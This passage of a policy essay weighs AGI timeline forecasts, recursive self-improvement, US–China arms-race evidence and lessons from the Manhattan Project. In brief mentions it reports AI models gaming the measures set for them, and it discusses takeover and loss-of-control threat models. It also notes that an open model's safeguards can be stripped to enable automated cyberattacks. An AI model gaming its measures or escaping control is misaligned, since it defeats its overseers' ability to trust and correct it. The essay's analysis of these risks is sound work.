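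Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Still, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

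The two studies are compatible. A company whose staff choose the questions and catch the mistakes may go twice as fast with AI's help, even if the same AI, working alone, searches for lucky results. But very short timelines require the staff to become unnecessary. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Todd extended that curve and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, which is a strong conclusion to draw from six months of one company's data about itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average on Epoch's own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier trial on the work of one Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task.

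### The sceptics of rapid self-improvement

Some sceptics doubt that progress would keep accelerating even if AI took over the research. Erdil is sceptical of what enthusiasts call a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion in which only the software improves while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed.

Whether the explosion keeps going depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each advance doubles the speed of research but the next one takes three times as much work. The next advance then takes one and a half times as long to arrive, so the explosion peters out. If the next advance takes only one and a half times as much work, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress keeps speeding up. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this runaway case much more than a 10–20% chance over the next three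 years.

Cindy Wu raised another doubt in a reply to Patel on X, arguing that most of the work of making AGI lies in turning vague concepts into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that breakthroughs tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. This is a fair answer about breakthroughs that people have already made, but Epoch's experiment supports Wu on gaming, because both models had a clear measure to improve and both gamed it.

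Rendall and colleagues take rapid progress seriously, but they cite two pieces as perhaps the strongest arguments against it. These are *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* by the philosopher David Thorstad and *The Goodhart Singularity* by Tom Reed. Thorstad argues that the idea of runaway self-improvement rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Rendall and colleagues also relay the point that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

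### Planning for a date nobody knows

Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive late can still have good reason to plan for an early date. If AGI comes in three years, this year is a third of the time left, compared with a twenty-fifth if it comes in 25 years. Each person working on safety will also matter more if AGI comes early, because few others will have worked on it. If it comes late, people who are now at school will do most of the work, and they will know far more about the systems involved. A researcher who divided her effort strictly by probability would therefore give too little to the early case.

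This argument works better for a researcher than for a government. A researcher can take what everyone else does as given and look for gaps. A government's choice changes what others do, including China, so it can't treat a crash programme as a small bet on an unlikely case. If AGI turned out to be 20 years off, merged laboratories would be hard to separate, and any programme China had started in response would be hard to stop.

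Planning for an early date can also damage advisers' credibility. Officials who are told in 2026 that AGI is two years away, and don't see it in 2028, may stop listening just as the danger becomes real. This is more likely if their advisers don't clearly distinguish "this will probably happen soon" from "we would be badly exposed if it did".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives early, within five years, and a 70% chance that it arrives late. Congress can launch a crash programme now, or it can prepare gradually by training inspectors, improving security and drafting laws. Each policy gets a score in each case, and higher is better.

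| Policy | AGI arrives early (30%) | AGI arrives late (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 100 | 20 | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 |
| Gradual preparation | 10 | 50 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50 = 38 |

The crash programme is the better choice even though AGI will probably come late. It is 90 points better if AGI comes early and only 30 points worse if it comes late, so it has the higher expected value whenever the chance of early arrival is above 25%.

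But the result is sensitive to the assumed payoffs. Suppose a premature crash programme would provoke a rival and exhaust the patience of Congress, making it worth 5 points in the late case instead of 20. Its expected value would drop to 33.5, below that of gradual preparation. A mixed plan might beat both. If Congress paid for security and testing now and agreed in advance what evidence would trigger a larger programme, the plan might be worth 60 points in the early case and 45 in the late one, for an expected value of 49.5.

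The 100 in the table is the most doubtful figure, because it depends on the assumption that a crash programme does a great deal of good if AGI is near. Critics think the programme would make an early AGI more dangerous. If they are right and the programme is worth only 5 points in that case, gradual preparation is better whether AGI comes early or late. Someone could then be certain that AGI was coming in 2028 and still have no reason to support the programme.

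Preparing now because of uncertainty is much easier to defend. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ by more than a factor of two on the chance of an explosion before 2029, but they agree that the world needs a sensible plan. A 20% chance of something that large amply justifies one.

### Short timelines, different policies

People who expect AGI soon disagree about what to do. Aschenbrenner wants a government project. Hassabis expects AGI within three years and runs a company trying to build it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. He wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) have caught up, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast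 With Paul Christiano*.

Kokotajlo expects AGI about as early as Aschenbrenner did, but he wants to delay superintelligence. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he co-wrote, gives both the United States and China a part in the delay. He and Erdil both think that if making superintelligence go well will take a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo have roughly similar forecasts for AGI but want different policies. This is because Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty with China is fanciful and that a lead can provide time for safety work, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. A new estimate of when AGI will arrive would not resolve these disagreements.

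A very short timeline can count against a national project. If superintelligence were a year away, it might well arrive before Congress had passed a budget, let alone before anyone had merged the laboratories or secured them against foreign spies. If AGI were 20 years away, there would be time to try measures that are easier to reverse. The case for starting a crash programme now is probably strongest if AGI is between three and ten years away, so its supporters have to argue that AGI is far enough away for the programme to work, as well as that it is coming soon.

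## What makes a competition an arms race, and whether the United States and China are in one

A crash programme to reach AGI first also needs a rival. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. The argument depends on the claim about China, and anyone who calls the competition an "arms race" makes much the same assumption. Yet Thompson says many people around the AI industry have defended American strategy to him just after saying they were not China experts.

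### Four conditions

The strategist Colin Gray gave a widely used definition of an arms race in 1971. At least two parties must see each other as adversaries, must be adding to their weapons or improving them quickly, and must plan their forces with an eye to what the other has done or may do. With one condition that Gray leaves implicit, this gives four things to check:

1. The rivals know whom they are racing.
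2. They are building military goods, meaning things that help them fight or deter.
3. Each side's build-up responds to the other's.
4. What a side gains depends on its strength relative to the other's, so an advance by one leaves the other worse off.

The condition about responses is the hardest to check, because two countries can both build quickly for reasons of their own. In the 1930s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson expressed the difference in an equation:

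change in *x* per year = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *x* is a country's own stock of arms and *y* is its rival's. The number *k* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, *a* measures how much the cost of its existing arms holds it back, and *g* covers motives for arming that don't depend on the rival's arms, such as ambition or an old grievance. If the rival has 100 units of arms and *k* is 0.1, the rival's arsenal adds 10 units a year to the country's own build-up. If *k* is zero, the rival's arsenal has no effect on that build-up, even if both countries are arming quickly.

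For policy, *k* can matter more than the size of either arsenal. If China's *k* is close to zero, China won't change its pace when the United States speeds up or slows down. The Forethought researchers who expect China to accelerate in response to a merged Western project are assuming that China's *k* is well above zero.

### Dreadnoughts, the Moon and electric motors

The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 meets all four conditions. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns where most earlier battleships had four. The ship made Britain's own large fleet obsolete along with everyone else's, so Germany saw a chance to catch up, and in 1908 it moved to building four big ships a year. In 1909 British ministers argued over whether to order four or six, and eventually ordered eight. A British fleet of 20 dreadnoughts was worth much more against a German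 fleet of 13 than against one of 30.

The space race had clear rivals who responded to each other. President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. But a Moon landing has no military use (though the rockets had a lot in common with missiles), and the contest had a definite end. Once Americans had walked on the Moon, the government cancelled the last few planned landings and made its final one in 1972. An arms race has no such end, so it doesn't make sense for a country in one to compete at a pace it can't sustain.

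Ordinary commercial competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, also watch each other closely and respond. But the company that falls behind loses sales rather than its safety, and both companies can prosper if more people fly.

Electricity fits the idea of an arms race worst of all. Countries gained from it mainly by using it, whether or not their neighbours had it too, and they gained slowly. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, and about half only around 1920. Owners had laid out their factories around the shafts and belts of one big steam engine, and they had to rearrange the whole building before separate motors paid off.

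The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this kind of history to make an argument about national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world in chemistry in the late 19th century, but Ding thinks the United States rose further because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who could apply new machine tools in one industry after another. If AI is a technology of this kind, a country that gets the best model six months late but teaches far more of its firms to use it will gain more from it than its rival. Being first would then matter much less than supporters of a crash programme assume.

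Ding's argument depends on adoption being slow and difficult. If Aschenbrenner is right that AI will soon slot into a job like a new employee, a country won't need decades of engineering education to benefit from it. Being early also matters for some uses, even if it doesn't for most. A state with a six-month lead in finding flaws in other people's software could do a lot of damage in that time.

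### Chips, chatbots and superintelligence

"AI" covers several competitions, and they score quite differently on the four conditions.

| Competition | Identified rivals | Military goods | Build-ups respond to each other | Gains depend on relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts, 1906–14 | Britain and Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Space race, 1957–69 | United States and Soviet Union | Partly | Yes | Mostly in prestige |
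| Electricity, from the 1880s | None | Only indirectly | Hardly | No |
| AI chips | United States and China | Partly, since most serve ordinary customers | Yes | Yes for governments, less so for buyers |
| Chatbots | Mainly companies | Few | Yes, between companies | For market share, though users gain everywhere |
| ASI | American companies, perhaps China | Yes, if it gives a decisive military advantage | Unclear in China's case | Yes, unless nobody can control it |

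Chips are the closest parallel to the dreadnoughts, but the contest over them is closer to an embargo and a drive for self-sufficiency than to two navies building ships. Since 2022 the US government has restricted the chips that companies may sell to China, so Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H800, that it could still sell there. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and ordinary internet users in both countries talked about the result. American officials concluded that the controls had gaps and needed tightening. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, concluded that the controls had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate. Each government thus found a reason to do more of what it was already doing.

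The internet users used less warlike language. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Liu and Widder conclude that the race is "not a fact that the commentary describes", and that talk of a race helps to justify the spending that people later cite as proof of the race. This goes further than their evidence, because a study of how people talked about one model can't settle what either government is building.

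The rivalry over chatbots looks much more like commercial competition than an arms race. OpenAI's closest rivals, Anthropic and Google, are also in California. Britain did not sell battleships to Germany during their naval arms race, but American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models and have faced questions from Congress about it.

A race to ASI would be an unusual mix of an arms race and the race to the Moon. If Aschenbrenner is right that ASI would give a decisive military advantage, the race would have a finish line, and the winner would gain more military power than any number of dreadnoughts could provide. American companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, so whether the United States and China are in a race depends on whether China is trying to build it first.

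### Thin ice

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks "arms race" would be a bad description even if both countries were hurrying. In a typical arms race, according to her 2023 Time essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, both sides would prefer that neither armed, but each feels safer arming whatever the other does. One side can win such a race. With AI, she argues, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else.

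Grace's own analogy is a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. But one person thinks Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. Whether he should depends on how much safety people gain by going slowly, how far one person's caution protects the rest, how bad it is to arrive second, and whether others will speed up if he does. Grace thinks going slowly could be the best choice even if others sprint.

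Grace's analogy shows well what a word like "race" leaves out. But it addresses whether racing would be wise, and Bob may sprint even if it is unwise, so the argument leaves open what China is doing. The argument also depends on how thin the ice is. A president who put the chance of losing control at 1% and expected a Chinese victory to be permanent could accept everything Grace says about the structure of the problem and still race.

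### Evidence against a Chinese race to superintelligence

When the USCC published its recommendation in November 2024, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence for this in the commission's report and found none. He also found mistakes that an expert reader would have caught, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a "model".

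Hawks often quote the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely thought was only a little more ambitious than current market forecasts. A government that expected AGI to transform the economy would presumably have aimed higher.

This is a strong criticism of the commission but weaker evidence about China. The plan came out five years before ChatGPT, and most people have changed their minds about AI since then. China could also have a secret programme. Lovely argued only that people who wanted a wartime effort should have had evidence that China was racing, and did not say that it wasn't.

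In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found little evidence that China's leaders were seeking a decisive advantage through superintelligence, and much more that they wanted to use AI across the economy. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave had warned that talk of a race could do harm whether or not anyone was racing.

Chinese policy since then mostly fits his reading. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in August 2025, sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Some Chinese scholars also worry about adoption, which makes sense if they think AI is like electricity. Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that heavy spending on AI had brought few efficiency gains outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese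 Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives two reasons why Chinese developers pursue "other axes of progress": constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities. Which reason dominates matters a lot, because a company short of chips might join a race to ASI as soon as it could buy enough, whereas one following government priorities would wait for those priorities to change. American export controls make the two reasons hard to tell apart, since nobody can see what Chinese companies would do with unlimited chips.

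Leading Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese essay on AI and global governance, Zhou Li (周, 2026) puts the cost of using these models at a fraction of that of comparable American ones, in some cases less than a tenth. A state that saw such models as weapons would be unlikely to let companies post them online. But the language of racing is not only American, since Zhou also describes governments everywhere treating AI as the commanding heights of the future and competing fiercely for it.

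### Evidence for one

Some Chinese companies do say that they want superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was a certainty but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was an ASI able to improve itself. He laid out a three-stage roadmap in which AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally surpasses them.

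So Americans are not the only ones who aim to build ASI. But Wu was also selling cloud computing, and a company's roadmap doesn't show what the Chinese government plans to do. Alibaba's budget was also modest for a race. It had committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and Wu said it would add more. Microsoft had planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year.

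Chinese laboratories now discuss recursive self-improvement openly too. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in ASI. He warns that such attitudes can change quickly. The attitude to AGI already has, since Thompson recalls that for a long time several experts insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled" at all.

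If a laboratory made a model that trained itself, its government's original intentions might not matter much. A company can start an intelligence explosion for commercial reasons, and a government that had only wanted better factories would then have to decide what to do with the result.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the most hostile official account in November 2026, after seven months of gathering company documents and receiving classified briefings. They accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy those models' abilities. They also found that state funds and subsidised computing power were keeping these developers in business despite heavy losses.

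Their most worrying evidence concerns hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can remove the Chinese model's safeguards. Automated hacking is a military good by any reasonable definition, and this model means China is not far behind in it.

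The committees' report is weaker evidence of a race to ASI than it looks. The committees write that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses stolen intelligence to close the gap, but they say Beijing wants market share and lasting dependence on Chinese technology. Their main comparison is with Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap network equipment Congress later had to pay $5 billion to replace. Copying a rival's outputs is also better for staying close behind than for getting ahead, because the copier has to wait for the leader to make something worth copying.

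The report has a classified annex, which may contain more. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Imposing those restrictions would be a better sign of a race than any chief executive's conference remarks, because China would be giving up foreign users it has worked to win to keep an advantage to itself.

On the public evidence, the United States and China are in something close to an arms race over chips and perhaps over AI for hacking. The Chinese state could be racing to build ASI, but nobody has shown that it is.

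### Official statements in 2026

The American position is clearer. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development, but only to the extent that American firms could keep their lead over China. In Richardson's terms, both men were describing a high *k*.

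China's foreign ministry answered Amodei by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The statement shows little about what China is building, since a country that is behind has good reason to tell the leader to stop racing. Xin Qiang of Fudan University, one of the experts in Chen's article, also objected that the rules for AI should not lock in existing advantages, which suggests that he cares about relative position.

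Chinese officials also differ about what there is to fear. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that put deepfakes and threats to social stability first and cyberattacks second. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay did not mention human extinction.

Two months later, on 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an article on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might come to pursue aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and might endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, said that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk. The article's publication suggests that influential people in the Party take the idea seriously. But the article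 did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Belief in an intelligence explosion could also lead a government either to slow down or to race, and Aschenbrenner, who believes in one, concluded that his country should get there first.

### The Trump–Xi meetings

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. Officials from the two countries discussed AI shortly before the Washington summit. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) counts this as their first AI dialogue, although diplomats had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Trump played down the prospect of an agreement. On 24 September, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says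 No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The next night the White House announced that the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In China's record, Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

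The White House added that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use it too. In American documents from that autumn, "super intelligence" may therefore mean AI in general rather than ASI. This may also be true of the House committees' remark about what America is racing to build.

Two countries can have a hotline and still be in an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union then multiplied its nuclear arsenal. Trump did not present the dialogue with China as a move away from competition. The day after the White House announcement, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

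The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official English record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. Trump warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

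*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), a fuller Chinese account by the Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), includes a remark by Trump that the English version omits. He names "super intelligence", after farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. Given his use of the term, he probably meant AI in general. Xi still calls it "artificial intelligence" in the same account, so it is doubtful how far China has accepted the new name.

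Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump went further, saying that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would be broader than the understanding President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

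Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions joint guardrails or an agreement on military decisions. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, found little of substance in Trump's press conference. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but it commits China to much less.

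Both leaders seem to find it useful to be seen discussing the danger, which the commission did not seem to when it made its recommendation two years earlier. But a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would not stop either country from building ASI. It would also be hard to verify, since a human who approves every target in two seconds is still involved. The two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, but it is unclear from Xinhua's accounts whether the plan will cover AI.

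## What the atomic bomb project shows about races

The original Manhattan Project is one of the best-known cases of American officials misjudging a rival's plans. The scientists who called for it believed they were racing Nazi Germany, which never made a comparable effort. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield used this history to warn people in effective altruism that they could make the same mistake about AGI.

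### The race with Germany

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, which showed how such a reaction might work, and Szilárd feared that Germany would use it to make a bomb. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilárd had largely written. In it, Einstein asked for an official to keep in touch with the physicists and for help in finding money for experiments. This was much less than a Manhattan Project, which Belfield describes the letter as advocating.

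Work moved slowly for the next two years, and the government spent very little on it. In the summer of 1941, a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. Roosevelt approved a full programme on 9 October 1941, two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, and it employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

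Germany decided against trying to build an atomic bomb in June 1942, before the Americans had built any of their big plants. According to Belfield, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. A bomb project would have competed with arms factories for workers and raw materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Germany kept some reactor research going but never tried to build the factories that a bomb would need.

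The Americans did not find this out for more than two years. In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, heard from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb to deter, and he resigned, the only scientist to do so. Officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. A reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that Rotblat had acted on information available to everyone at Los Alamos.

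Germany surrendered in May 1945. As Klare (2025) points out in The Nation, the leaders of Los Alamos then sped up their work, although the threat that had justified it was gone. In July, Szilárd and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, but it never reached him.

### The race with the Soviet Union

American secrecy about the bomb revealed that the country was working on one. In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on uranium fission. He concluded that both countries were working on a weapon. A small Soviet project began the next year, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Stalin gave it the highest priority in August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

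The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Belfield thinks the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because of espionage on a huge scale. But David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, judged that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies. Either way, the American lead would have been shorter than the decade US officials had expected.

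In Richardson's terms, Germany's *k* was close to zero and the Soviet Union's was high. The Americans hurried to beat Germany, which wasn't racing, and their success gave the Soviet Union a reason to start. Without the American project, Stalin might still have built a bomb, but later. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, and speculates that international control would have had better prospects if the weapons had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. This assumes that the British, who had already concluded that a bomb would work, would not have pursued one either.

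The four-year American monopoly on the bomb bears on Aschenbrenner's premise that being first would be decisive. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, yet Stalin still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. A lead in AI might give a bigger advantage, because a company can copy a finished model in minutes, whereas each early bomb took huge factories months to make.

A lead might also be harder to keep. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord argues from the Soviet spying that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. Rival teams would stay close behind, so a project that put off its safety research until just before it had a powerful system would have very little time for it. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety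 depends on Ord being wrong.

### The missile gap

Belfield's other main case is the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. A month later, a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958, the air force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps even 1959. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

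Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer as a young analyst at RAND. Neither he nor a colleague of the same age joined the generous pension plan, because they doubted they would live to collect it. Belfield finds this atmosphere strikingly similar to that of effective altruism and AI safety, where he has also heard people say that they don't bother with pensions. These people are clearly sincere, but so were the RAND analysts, who turned out to be wrong.

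New intelligence in 1961 showed that estimates of several hundred Soviet ICBMs were far too high. Ellsberg recalled that the Soviet Union had exactly four, at one site, against about 40 American ones, while the declassified estimate from September 1961 was 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had contributed to the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The United States kept building ICBMs anyway, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000.

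Belfield thinks the scare brought the build-up of ICBMs forward by about five years. He also suggests that the Americans made matters worse by revealing the truth in a speech on 21 October 1961 that humiliated Khrushchev. He links the speech to the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, but the link is weak because Khrushchev had already announced the test on 17 October.

### Belfield's three lessons

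Belfield's first piece of advice is to make sure there is a race before joining one. He suggests watching whether a rival's best researchers stop publishing, where its computing power goes and what its government spends. Flyorov noticed the first of these signs in 1942 and correctly concluded that other countries were working on a bomb. Belfield worries that people will call for a crash programme as soon as they think a rival has more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first.

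He also warns against secrecy. The 1961 estimate was classified above top secret, so most people arguing about the missile gap could not learn that there was no gap. A national AI project would have the same problem, because its main justification would be what China is doing, and officials would classify much of the evidence, as the House committees have already done with one annex to their November report.

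Belfield's third lesson is that scientists should not give up their power too easily. Neither the bomb nor the ICBM programme could have moved as fast as it did without experts to call for it and carry it out. One reader objected that Szilárd had used his power very effectively and simply had the wrong beliefs. Belfield replied that he meant experts can decline to join the calls for a race, and can leave once it turns out that there isn't one. These choices probably matter more for AI than they did in 1942, because a few hundred AI researchers have skills that a government could not easily replace.

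Other readers questioned how much one can conclude from two cases. Christian Ruhl, a researcher who has written with Belfield on arms races, thought the argument relied on hindsight. In 1941 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb, and the consequences of being second would have been appalling. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to support the project at the time. But that doesn't explain why so little changed when better information arrived in 1944 and again in 1961.

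Another reader pointed out that Belfield had picked cases that suit his argument. Belfield also mentions the mid-1950s, when American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers and the United States built a fleet of over 2,500. The Soviet Union produced only 93 of the model that caused the alarm. But the Americans also made the opposite mistake by underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and the British may well have been right about German dreadnoughts. Belfield answered that he wanted to tell a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out which error is more common. His history therefore supports spending a lot on finding out what China is doing, but it doesn't support assuming that China isn't racing.

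### How far AI resembles the bomb

The comparison with the bomb has become popular in Washington. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief AI officer, would rather copy the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the AI race differ in several ways that matter for policy.

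| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme | Leading AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | One kind of weapon | A Moon landing, with useful by-products | Systems with thousands of uses |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Mainly investors, lenders and customers |
| Secrecy | Almost total | Low | Companies hide their methods but sell access |
| Finish | A test explosion in July 1945 | A landing in July 1969 | None that everyone would accept |
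| Who decides on use | The president | NASA, under the president | Mainly the heads of companies |

Chessen and Martell (2025) reject the bomb as a model in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, mainly because AI has so many uses. They think the comparison encourages people to expect a "wonder weapon" that wins just by existing, and they agree with Ding that applying AI widely matters more. They also think a secret military programme would destroy public trust. They cite nuclear power, which they say has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but never recovered from its association with the bomb.

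Their own programme would include AI education, help for small businesses, safety research, more power stations and careful diplomacy with China. These are sensible things to fund, but together they don't look much like Apollo. President Kennedy gave NASA a single goal and a deadline, and everyone could see on television whether it had succeeded. An effort to spread AI through the economy would have no such clear end point. Apollo was also a race against a rival power, so the name alone probably wouldn't reassure China.

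Supporters can draw different lessons from the same history. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) argues that the real lessons are the importance of talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them. The wartime project relied on talent from abroad, including Szilárd, Fermi and many of their colleagues who had fled fascism in Europe. But a secret AI project might have to exclude the foreign researchers whom American companies now employ.

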